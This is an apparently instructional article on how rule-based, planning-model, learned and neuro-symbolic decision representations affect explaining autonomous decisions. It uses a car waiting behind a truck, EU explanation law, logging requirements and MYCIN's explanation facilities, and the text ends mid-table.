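# Choosing between rules, planning models and learned models when autonomous decisions must be explained

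## Decisions, representations and explanations

An autonomous decision is a choice of action that a machine makes and carries out without waiting for a person to approve it. Driverless cars and mobile robots make such decisions constantly, and the people around them sometimes want to know why. The explanations anyone can truthfully give depend on the decision representation, which is the form in which the system stores whatever it uses to choose its actions. Engineers can write rules, build a mathematical model for the system to plan with, train a neural network on data, or combine these.

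*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), a paper on machines that learn when to ask for help, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, a person takes the controls. Under verified autonomy, the machine proposes an action and needs approval to carry it out. Under supervised autonomy, it acts while a person stands by to intervene, and under unsupervised autonomy, it acts without human involvement. Only the last two levels produce autonomous decisions, because at the first two a person makes the final decision. A machine can change levels from one action to the next.

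### A car behind a truck

A car stopped behind a truck on a two-lane road can wait or cross into the oncoming lane to pass. The car cannot determine from its sensors whether the truck is about to move, and the truck may be hiding an oncoming car.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) starts from a similar scene. A passenger whose car has sat behind a truck for a long time cannot tell from the back seat whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass, or suffering from a technical fault.

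Accounting for hidden vehicles can help a planner avoid a collision. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) describes a simulation in which a car came up behind a stopped vehicle while another approached in the opposite lane. A planner that ignored the areas it could not see pulled out as soon as the visible vehicle had passed. It then detected another vehicle, found no safe way out, stopped in the middle of the lane and collided. A planner that allowed for unseen traffic waited and drove on once the stopped vehicle moved. Waiting might not have worked behind a vehicle that stayed in place, such as a truck unloading furniture.

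A state describes the situation at one moment, for example that the truck has been stationary for twenty seconds and the visible part of the oncoming lane is empty. An action is something the system can do in that state, here wait or pass. A policy maps each state to the action the system takes in it. Some policies are stochastic: they give a probability for each action, and the system chooses one at random according to those probabilities.

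### Four ways to hold a decision

A rule-based system decides by applying if-then statements that people wrote. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) gives an example from MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. Under this rule, if the patient has meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence for three organisms, with a weight of 0.4 for E. coli and lower weights for the others. Such a rule is symbolic, meaning that it consists of named concepts and explicit relations between them, so a person can read each step. MYCIN only gave advice, but a car could use rules of the same form to choose between waiting and passing.

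In a Markov decision process (MDP), people specify which states can occur, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how good or bad the results are. A planning algorithm then calculates a policy, which gives the action to take in each state. Nobody has to write a rule such as "wait behind trucks". If the car waits, it does so because the algorithm calculated that waiting had the best expected result, and anyone who wants the reason has to look at the probabilities and values that people specified.

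A learned model gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data. It is usually a neural network, a large chain of simple arithmetic operations. It may have learned by imitating recorded human driving or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Saulières (2025) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, that networks are used when the states or actions are continuous or too numerous for a table. However, a network's parameters have no labels, so an engineer could print all of them and not find an entry for trucks.

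A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols or rules in one decision process. Saulières describes work in which a planner produces a sequence of named high-level actions and a separately learned policy carries out each one. In the car, the planner would choose "pass" and a network would steer. A network can also come first, turning camera images into "truck, stationary" before the rules are applied. Most rule-based cars would need something like this, because their rules refer to objects such as trucks and cameras produce only pixels. How much of the decision a person can read depends on which steps the network handles.

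### The Markov decision process

In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an MDP is a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states.
- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward, a number that scores the move from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. Costs such as delay or a collision are negative rewards.
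- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away has a present value of about 35. With $\gamma = 0.5$, its present value is about 0.1, so it has almost no effect on the system's behavior.

"Markov" refers to the form of $P$. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that matters has to be part of the state. If the length of the wait matters, for example, the state has to record it. A state that omits something relevant limits explanation as well as performance. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* describes a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and whose model does not distinguish the two. If a supervisor consistently approves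 only the push doors, the approvals will look random to the robot, and no explanation drawn from its model could mention the actual difference.

The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward, after discounting, of taking that action now and following a given policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s' \in S} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\,\bigr]$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the value of the next state, meaning the total discounted reward expected from then on under the same policy. The Q-value of an action adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, and averages this sum over every state the action might lead to, weighted by probability. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state, where the Q-values are computed assuming the system keeps choosing the best action afterward.

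A plain MDP assumes that the system can observe the full state, which the car behind the truck cannot do. Its problem is strictly a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the system's observations give it only partial information about the state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) gives two reasons why driving calls for this extension, objects that block the view and the unknown intentions of other road users, both of which apply to the car behind the truck.

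An MDP can also describe a problem without being inside the machine that solves it, and this is easy to miss. In Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the agent starts with rough Q-values and corrects them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward $r$ that the agent just received with the best Q-value available in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. The update does not require $P$ or $R$, so when training ends the agent has a table or a network of Q-values but no model of what trucks do. Sakai and Nagai (2021) point out in *Explainable Autonomous Robots* that an agent without an environment model can explain an action only by saying that it should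 maximise cumulative reward. The same explanation applies to every action the agent takes, so it does not tell the passenger why the agent chose this one.

### What an explanation can be about

"Why did it do that?" can be a request for several different things. For the car, they might run like this:

| Subject of the explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| One action | Why is the car waiting now? |
| The whole policy | In what circumstances does it pass? |
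| The objective | How much delay is it set to accept to avoid a given risk? |
| The model of the environment | How likely is the truck to move, according to the model? |
| The algorithm | How does the planner search, or how did the network train? |

Research on explaining reinforcement learning has concentrated on whole policies and single actions. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled the categories of three earlier surveys of reinforcement learning and counted 192 papers that explain whole policies, 105 that explain single actions, 17 that explain how learning produced the policy, and 3 that explain what the agent is optimising. The last figure probably understates interest in objectives. In most reinforcement learning an engineer wrote the reward function, so researchers may see little there to discover.

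Rachum and colleagues also argue that a single action can be too narrow a thing to explain and a whole policy too broad. They imagine a music service that answers one request in ten with "The Final Countdown". The song is a defensible choice each time, but the pattern needs explaining. A car that hesitates behind trucks but never behind vans would pose the same problem.

Even with the subject fixed, the answer depends on the comparison the questioner has in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?", where "that" is called the foil. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a barn fire. Oxygen was a cause of the fire, but citing it is useless as an answer because the neighbouring buildings also had oxygen and did not burn. An answer to "Why wait rather than pass?" should refer to the oncoming lane. "Why wait rather than turn round?" has the same fact, waiting, but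 a different foil, and the oncoming lane may have little to do with the answer.

### Traces, justifications and faithful explanations

In the spring of 1979 William Swartout had medical students and fellows try out a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess, and recorded their questions. One user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction. The program could describe its steps, such as multiplying the dose by 0.75 if the patient's serum calcium was above 10. But it could not give the reason, which is that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, because its programmers had used that knowledge without putting it in the code. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

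The program's account of its steps is a trace, a record of what a system actually did to reach a decision. It lacks a justification, the reason a rule or an objective is a good one. A car's log may show that it waited because a rule required 150 metres of clear view, but whoever chose that distance would have to explain why it is 150 metres and not 80.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what actually produced the decision, and plausible if the listener finds it convincing. Sakai and Nagai show how much the two can differ. People accept that a system diagnosed influenza because of joint pain, since they would have reasoned the same way, but they refuse to believe that it did so because of a scraped knee, even if it did. Asking listeners whether an explanation satisfies them therefore cannot establish that it is faithful.

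Swartout observed that if programmers store explanations as ready-made text beside the code, they can change the code and forget to update the text, so the explanations no longer match what the program does. Text that the program generates from its own code and execution trace stays consistent with them. The modern counterpart of ready-made text is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision. Such an explanation may be correct, but that has to be demonstrated.

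*DriveFoundry* (2026) pairs driving decisions with written reasons. In one case, a large truck occupies an intersection, the decision is to keep the lane and yield, and the reason given is that the truck blocks the path ahead. Anyone looking at the image would find this reason plausible, but they would find it just as plausible if something else in the image had led to the decision. Other evidence is therefore needed to show that the explanation is faithful to how the decision was made.

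Regular behaviour is not enough to explain a decision either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) covers 252 runs in which an automated vehicle met a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane. It stopped in 168 runs and drove past without stopping in 84. Each test case gave the same outcome in all three runs, and the obstacle's sideways position separated stops from passes much more sharply than its angle did. These results are a useful description of the policy, but they don't show what the vehicle computed.

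### Why sequences are harder to explain

Much of the research on explaining AI developed around single classifications, such as whether a picture shows a zebra. A common method is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. In the zebra example, the stripes get high scores, and most people accept that as an explanation.

In their 2026 overview *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that the approach is inadequate for sequential decisions. They define these as a series of related decisions that an agent makes over time in pursuit of a goal or reward, where earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states can all influence each decision. For the waiting car, feature attribution might highlight the back of the truck, but it would not show what the waiting is meant to achieve or what the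 car will do if the truck stays put.

In the Q-value formula, waiting has a lower immediate reward than passing because it loses a little time. Any reason to wait must come from the later terms, which cover states the car has not reached. If the car waits to avoid a hidden oncoming car, the collision that would explain its decision never happens. An observer therefore cannot find the reason in the scene or in a recording of what followed. It exists only in the system's assessment of passing, and some representations keep no such assessment that a person could inspect.

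Explaining behaviour over time raises further problems. The car may wait for forty seconds and then pass, and a passenger will want to know what changed. Events may occur that the model doesn't cover. A complete plan can run to hundreds or thousands of steps, so someone must decide which to leave out of the explanation. Baier and colleagues add that users are more likely to treat a system as an agent with intentions when it acts over time. A passenger may naturally say "the car is being careful", but that description fits a cautious objective, a sensor fault and a badly trained network equally well.

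Any single decision can be a step in a longer process, and a one-step problem is the easiest case of sequential decision making. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report by Baier, Keane and colleagues on the 2024 seminar behind the overview, mentions a doctor who receives a series of automated scan readings and needs an explanation that covers the whole series, though nobody involved would speak of a policy or a reward.

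### Performance and accountability

Someone choosing a representation mainly needs to know whether a more readable one reduces performance and whether it improves accountability.

A representation is readable to the extent that a person can follow it and predict the decision, a property that researchers call simulatability. Requiring a readable policy can reduce performance, because the best policy may be one that people cannot follow. There is no loss where a readable policy performs equally well, but whether such a policy exists has to be determined for each task.

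Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for a decision and others can compel that party to correct it. Readability might help, since an investigator who can see which rule sent the car into the oncoming lane knows what to ask about. But readability does not determine who must answer, and a manufacturer can accept full responsibility for a network that nobody can read.

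## Who needs an explanation, and who answers for the decision

Choosing a representation starts with a written requirement that lists the questions the system must be able to answer, who will ask them and how long each person can wait. A passenger behind the truck and a judge two years later may both ask why the car pulled out, but they will need different answers.

### The people who ask

| Who asks | Typical question | Time available | What would satisfy them |
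|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (a passenger or remote supervisor) | Is the car waiting or broken, and do I need to act? | Seconds | One sentence naming the obstacle and what happens next |
| Affected person (an oncoming driver who had to brake) | Why did it pull out, and can I dispute that? | Weeks | The main facts the car used, what would have changed the outcome, and whom to contact |
| Engineer | Which component caused this, and will it happen again? | Hours to weeks | A replay with the intermediate values |
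| Auditor | Did the car follow the approved procedure, here and in similar cases? | Weeks | Log entries tied to approved versions and check results |
| Accident investigator | What did the car detect, decide and do, and in what order? | Months | A time-stamped record that survives the crash |
| Court | Who was responsible, and did they take reasonable care? | Years | Preserved evidence, the reason for the rule or objective, and the name of whoever approved it |

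Some of these questions are about things that never happened. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) imagine a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. If its operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B, the rover can answer from stored information that its sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B. A nuclear inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a waste drum. The logs don't contain the answer because the rover never tried to go there. The software has to evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, which the paper calls a dry run. Anyone who expects questions like the inspector's should therefore require a working copy of the decision software as well as its logs.

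Luckcuck and colleagues recommend consulting representatives of every group that will rely on the explanations when writing requirements. In earlier work, they presented 16 people with nuclear scenarios and asked what they would want to know. They also warn that long explanations can do harm in an emergency, because reading them takes time the operator needs to avert the danger. They had not yet built their design, but their advice on writing requirements doesn't depend on it.

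IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades such requirements from 0 (no transparency) to 5, with separate levels for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 calls for documentation, level 3 for a system that can explain its most recent action on request, and level 4 for one that can explain what it would do in a given situation. For the same product, a buyer can ask for a high level for users and a lower one for the general public. The levels cover what each group can find out, and the designer can still choose the representation.

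### The GDPR and the Vienna credit case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in every sector. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may use them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

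The leading authority on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. The agency argued that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more.

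The Court held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data went into the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of a system does not excuse an organisation from meeting it. For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

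"Actually applied" is close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. An organisation that relies on a post-hoc explanation probably needs evidence that it matches what the system did. But even a complete trace can fail as an explanation. If a system applied sixty rules, the trace is faithful, but someone still has to reduce it to the few rules that mattered to the person asking. A Q-value equation or a file of network weights would fail more obviously.

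The ruling does not exclude neural networks. Whichever representation a system uses, an organisation can change one input, run the system again and report whether the result changes, provided it has kept the version that made the decision.

Trade secrets can still limit an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would expose secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR precludes such a blanket rule.

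### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. These include many of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

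| Article | Requirement | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 13 | The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, can interpret its output and use it appropriately | As for Article 12 |
| 14 | Human overseers can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output | As for Article 12 |
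| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person it affects | 2 August 2026 |

A system already on the market when the postponed duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since the Act's general start date. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can enforce the right to an explanation before then.

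On paper, Article 86 reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a system's output, so the right still applies when a human approves the final decision. It applies only if the person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may therefore have limited practical effect. The consumer federation BEUC wants the right to do more, and argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

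Under the logging duty in the European Commission's *Article 12*, logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Minimum contents are set only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other providers must decide for themselves whether to log model versions, random seeds or rejected actions. *Obligations on providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the minimum retention period as six months, which may run out before a dispute reaches court.

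Article 14 also leaves much to judgment. Its text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An overseer who is aware of this tendency may still give in to it, especially with only seconds to decide.

None of these articles requires a particular representation, so a company could comply with rules, a planning model or a neural network, as long as the people the law protects can get what they need from it. A new annex to the amended Act does distinguish between representations, but only to specify which kinds of system a certification body is competent to assess. Symbolic systems, expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation share one code, while machine learning has several.

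These laws do little for the passenger behind the truck. The car's decision to wait hardly depends on the passenger's personal data, so the GDPR right is unlikely to apply. Article 86 does not help either, because it excludes safety components in the management of road traffic, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes, and cars themselves come mainly under vehicle-approval law. A company that wants its passengers to get explanations has to set that requirement itself.

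### What to record

To reconstruct a decision, an engineer needs to load the same software, give it the same information and obtain the same action. That takes more than a video of the road:

- Inputs include the sensor data, the system's interpretation of them and anything it remembered from earlier. For the car, this could be its estimate that a hidden vehicle was approaching, or a timer counting how long it had waited.
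- Versions identify the exact rules, weights, reward values, maps and settings in use. An overnight update can replace all of them before anyone asks a question.
- Random seeds are the starting numbers from which software generates its "random" choices. Without them, a stochastic policy or a planner that samples possible futures may choose differently in the replay.
- Alternatives are the actions the system considered, with their scores or the reasons for rejecting them. "Why didn't it pass?" is hard to answer from a log that contains only "wait".
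- Checks are the safety tests that the chosen action had to pass. The log should give the measured value and the threshold as well as the result, because a clear view of 151 metres against a limit of 150 is not the same as one of 400.

Replay can fail even with all of this. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the rounding and can reverse the choice between two actions with almost equal scores. Storing the original scores is safer than relying on recomputing them.

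In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box" that, like an aircraft's flight data recorder, would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal status. Luckcuck and colleagues compare this proposal to their own design, which sends all of the system's information through one component that makes the high-level decisions and stores what an explanation will need. They point out that behaviour is difficult to explain if part of the system operates separately from that component. For example, it would be difficult to explain why a car's independent emergency brake activated if the brake used its own radar and kept no shared record.

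How much of the list comes free depends on the representation:

| Representation | What is easy to log | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The facts the system held and the rules it applied | Why each rule exists, and often which rules nearly applied |
| Planning model | The estimated state and the Q-value of each action | Why the rewards and probabilities have the values they do |
| Learned model | The inputs, the action and perhaps a score for each action | A reason in named concepts |
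| Neuro-symbolic system | The symbols that the network produced and the rules applied to them | How the network arrived at those symbols |

These are tendencies, and engineers can lose their benefits through design choices. If they compute a planner's policy in advance and install only a table of actions in the car, the Q-values remain on a server and the car's log contains almost as little information as a network's. None of the four records a justification unless someone writes it down, which was the problem Swartout had with the digitalis program.

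### The auditor's three questions

Mixed systems need extra care because some parts of their record are more trustworthy than others. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) examines this problem in drug manufacturing, where staff must investigate any departure from the approved process. In the proposed system, an explicit process model chooses the next step and a large language model carries it out. One step is to classify a problem as minor, major or critical. A layer between the two models checks that the answer is one of these three ratings, and that a critical rating triggers the compulsory notice to the regulator.

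An auditor reviewing the case asks why the step happened at that point, what evidence the language model considered and how it reached its judgment, and whether the result satisfied the formal constraints. The first question is symbolic, and the process model's trace shows the answer. The second is neural, and the language model's written rationale may not reflect the computation behind its judgment. For the third, the checking layer's record shows whether the constraints were met. Rombach and colleagues regard the process trace as faithful by construction and the rationale as a reconstruction after the fact. They propose marking every part of an explanation to show which kind it is.

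For the car, an auditor could ask why it was considering a pass at that moment, what led the camera network to report a clear lane, and whether the manoeuvre met the 150-metre rule. The first and third answers may be flawless while the second is wrong. Passed checks are good evidence about procedure, but they don't show whether an oncoming car was there. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own setting, where a severity rating can have the correct format and be factually incorrect. Their paper sets out a research agenda, and they say the approach has yet to be shown feasible in practice.

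### Who answers

A decision can be easy to explain even when nobody answers for it. Suppose the car pulled out because it measured 160 metres of clear view and its rule required 150. Anyone can read the rule, but the engineer who chose the number has left, the fleet operator isn't allowed to edit it, and the supplier regards it as the customer's setting.

CK's case came close to this. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what she needed: her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. Such a scoring method does not sound hard to read. But an Austrian court had already found in October 2019 that the agency had not given her enough information. The city authority that had to enforce that decision then concluded that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had supplied nothing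 further. CK was still in litigation in 2025. Her problem was that nobody had made the agency disclose its method. On a larger scale, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts with simple arithmetic, and this readable method still went uncorrected for years.

Whatever shaped the decision must therefore have a named owner with the power to change it. A rule's owner is the person who approves its wording and threshold, and a correction may take one line. Ownership of a planning model is often divided. One team sets the penalty for delay while another estimates how often stationary trucks move off, so an investigator has to find out which number was wrong before knowing whom to ask.

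A learned model's owners are the people who selected the training data, set the training objective and approved the release. To correct a bad decision, they usually have to retrain the model, which takes time and can change its behaviour elsewhere, so someone also needs the power to withdraw the model or forbid a manoeuvre in the meantime. In a neuro-symbolic system, someone must also own the boundary between the network and the rules. Otherwise, if the network wrongly reports a clear lane, the perception team can blame the rules team for accepting a weak signal, and the rules team can blame the perception team for sending it.

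A human supervisor who can only press the brake has no control over the threshold, and blaming that person because they were closest to the event leaves the same rule running in every other car. Drug manufacturers have a safeguard that would be useful here. Rombach and colleagues explain that the person who investigates a problem is not allowed to approve the corrective action.

### A requirement for the car behind the truck

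The numbers and job titles below are illustrative. The requirement does not mention a representation, so a buyer can hold all four against it.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to wait behind or pass a stationary vehicle on a two-lane road, including any change of mind |
| Passenger | Within two seconds of asking, hears what the car is waiting for and what would make it pass. A technical fault produces a different message. |
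| Other road users | Within a month of asking, receive a plain-language account of what the car detected, why it moved and what would have changed its action, with a contact for disputes |
| Engineer | Can replay the decision and change one input at a time |
| Auditor | Can list every pass in a given period with its check results, and can dry-run new situations on the same software version |
| Investigator | Can read the record without the manufacturer's help |
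| Court | Can obtain the written reason for the minimum clear view or the cost of delay, with the approver's name and the date |
| Record | Sensor data and their interpretation from 30 seconds before the decision to 10 seconds after it; remembered state; all versions and random seeds; the score or reason for rejection for both waiting and passing; the value, threshold and result of each check |
| Retention | One year for routine decisions. After a collision, near miss or complaint, until all proceedings end. |
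| Faithfulness | Every statement in an explanation refers to a log entry. Any statement from a post-hoc method carries a label and the evidence for its accuracy. |
| Owners | The head of driving policy owns the rules and objectives, the head of perception owns the training data and object detection, and the chief engineer owns the interface between them |
| Power to change | The safety director can forbid passing across the fleet within an hour. Owners must respond to a finding within 30 days, and somebody other than the investigator approves the correction. |

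## Explaining decisions made by written rules

Written rules seem to suit this requirement because the system can log every rule it applies. That log gives the auditor and the investigator most of what they need. The court is harder to satisfy because it wants the reason for a rule, which builders of rule-based systems have usually left out.

### How rules lead to a decision

A rule-based system has a set of rules, a list of current facts, and an interpreter, the program that picks the next rule to apply. In forward chaining, the interpreter starts from the facts. It finds a rule whose conditions all hold, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats until it reaches an action or no further rule applies.

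In backward chaining, the interpreter starts from a question, such as which organism is causing an infection. It searches for rules whose conclusions would answer the question and treats their conditions as new questions. If no rule can answer one of these, it prompts the user for the answer.

MYCIN mostly chained backward. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by the program's builders, describes backward and forward chaining as logically equivalent, so the choice mainly affects which questions come up and when. Backward chaining asks only for facts that bear on the goal, which suits a doctor with little time, but the doctor cannot volunteer a crucial fact before the program asks. The builders added a few forward rules to avoid silly questions. As soon as MYCIN was told that a patient was male, for instance, it inferred that the patient was not pregnant. Forward chaining is the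 natural choice for a car because its sensors deliver facts all the time.

When several rules apply at once and call for incompatible actions, the interpreter uses conflict resolution to choose between them. It may prefer the most specific rule, the rule that matches the newest facts, or the rule with the highest fixed priority.

This section covers rules that people wrote for a single kind of decision. It does not cover statutes that programmers have encoded as rules, rules that belief-desire-intention agents use to select a robot's plans, or rules that algorithms learn from data.

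### The truck in four rules

Here is a small rule base for the car, with illustrative numbers. A higher number means a higher priority. Rule 2 needs no priority because it only adds a fact.

| Rule | If | Then | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A vehicle is stationary ahead in the car's lane | Wait | 1 |
| 2 | A stationary vehicle has its hazard lights on | It is parked | – |
| 3 | The vehicle ahead is parked, and the view of the oncoming lane is clear for at least 150 metres | Pass | 2 |
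| 4 | A person is within 2 metres of the vehicle ahead | Wait | 3 |

Rule 4 is an exception to rule 3. Suppose the truck has its hazard lights on, the view is clear for 180 metres and someone is standing at the tailgate. The trace in plain English is:

1. The truck is stationary in the car's lane. Rule 1 applies: wait.
2. The truck's hazard lights are on. Rule 2 applies: the truck is parked.
3. The truck is parked, and the view is clear for 180 metres against a minimum of 150. Rule 3 applies: pass.
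4. A person is 1 metre from the truck, inside the limit of 2. Rule 4 applies: wait.
5. Rules 1, 3 and 4 conflict. Rule 4 has the highest priority. Decision: wait.

The passenger needs a much shorter explanation: "Waiting because someone is beside the parked truck. The car will pass once they have moved away." The second sentence isn't in the trace, so the software gets it by running the rules again without the person.

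Suppose the driver has parked the truck, left the hazard lights off and gone to lunch. Nobody is nearby and the view is still clear for 180 metres. Rule 2 does not apply, so the car cannot infer that the truck is parked, and rule 3 does not apply either. Only rule 1 is left, so the car waits until the driver comes back.

Suppose a rule-based self-driving car is stuck behind a parked truck whose hazard lights are off. The passenger hears that the car is waiting for the truck to move. This explanation is faithful and sounds sensible, but the car remains stuck. The trace of the rules the car applied is far more useful to an engineer, who can see within minutes that the rules treat a vehicle as parked only if its hazard lights are on.

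Careless wording could mislead even the engineer. Many rule interpreters treat anything they cannot establish as false. If the car's software could not determine whether a truck was parked, a log that read "the truck is not parked" would be wrong. MYCIN's rule language could express the difference between false and unknown. One rule, for example, applied only if the program had been unable to determine whether an organism grows in oxygen.

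The obvious fix is a fifth rule that treats any vehicle stationary for 60 seconds as parked, but this rule needs an exception for queues. A truck at the back of a queue for a level crossing also stands still for 60 seconds, and a car that pulls out to pass it will be stuck in the oncoming lane beside the queue. The car may not be able to tell that the exception applies, because the truck may block its view of the queue.

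### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s with several hundred rules. Under rule 9, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much the conditions strengthen belief in the conclusion. For favourable evidence it approximates

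$$CF(h,e) \approx \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of the hypothesis beforehand and $P(h \mid e)$ its probability given the evidence. If *Neisseria* had a probability of 0.2 and the test results raised it to 0.84, the certainty factor would be 0.64/0.8, or 0.8. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors $x$ and $y$, MYCIN combines them as $x + y(1-x)$, so each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1.

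According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the factors that experts assigned reflected both probability and the danger of failing to treat an organism. A doctor who read 0.8 in an explanation could not tell how much of it came from each.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and printed the rule it was trying to apply. MYCIN had already established that the organism was a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae family.

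When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up one goal and explained that it was determining the category because another rule used it to identify the organism. HOW moved down to the support for a conclusion. When the doctor asked how MYCIN knew that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited rule 27, which gave 0.8 for that conclusion and 0.2 for an organism that cannot grow in oxygen. When the doctor asked how it knew the result of the staining test, it answered that the doctor had supplied the result in reply to question 11. Every chain of HOW questions ends at something a person entered or at a rule that needs no further support.

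Both commands read a record that MYCIN kept as it worked. For each goal, the record listed the questions asked, the rules tried, and why any rule failed, so MYCIN could also answer questions about rules it had not used. Programmers had built all the rules from about 60 building blocks, each with a template for expressing it in English, so MYCIN could print a new rule made from the same blocks in English without extra work.

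MYCIN's WHY command showed only which rule needed a fact and what that rule would conclude. It could not explain why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, which a doctor might want to know instead. MYCIN did so because it tried rules in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order people had typed them in.

### Good advice that nobody used

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN's treatment recommendations on ten difficult meningitis cases chosen by a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods. For each case they collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford infectious disease faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that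 one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (out of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
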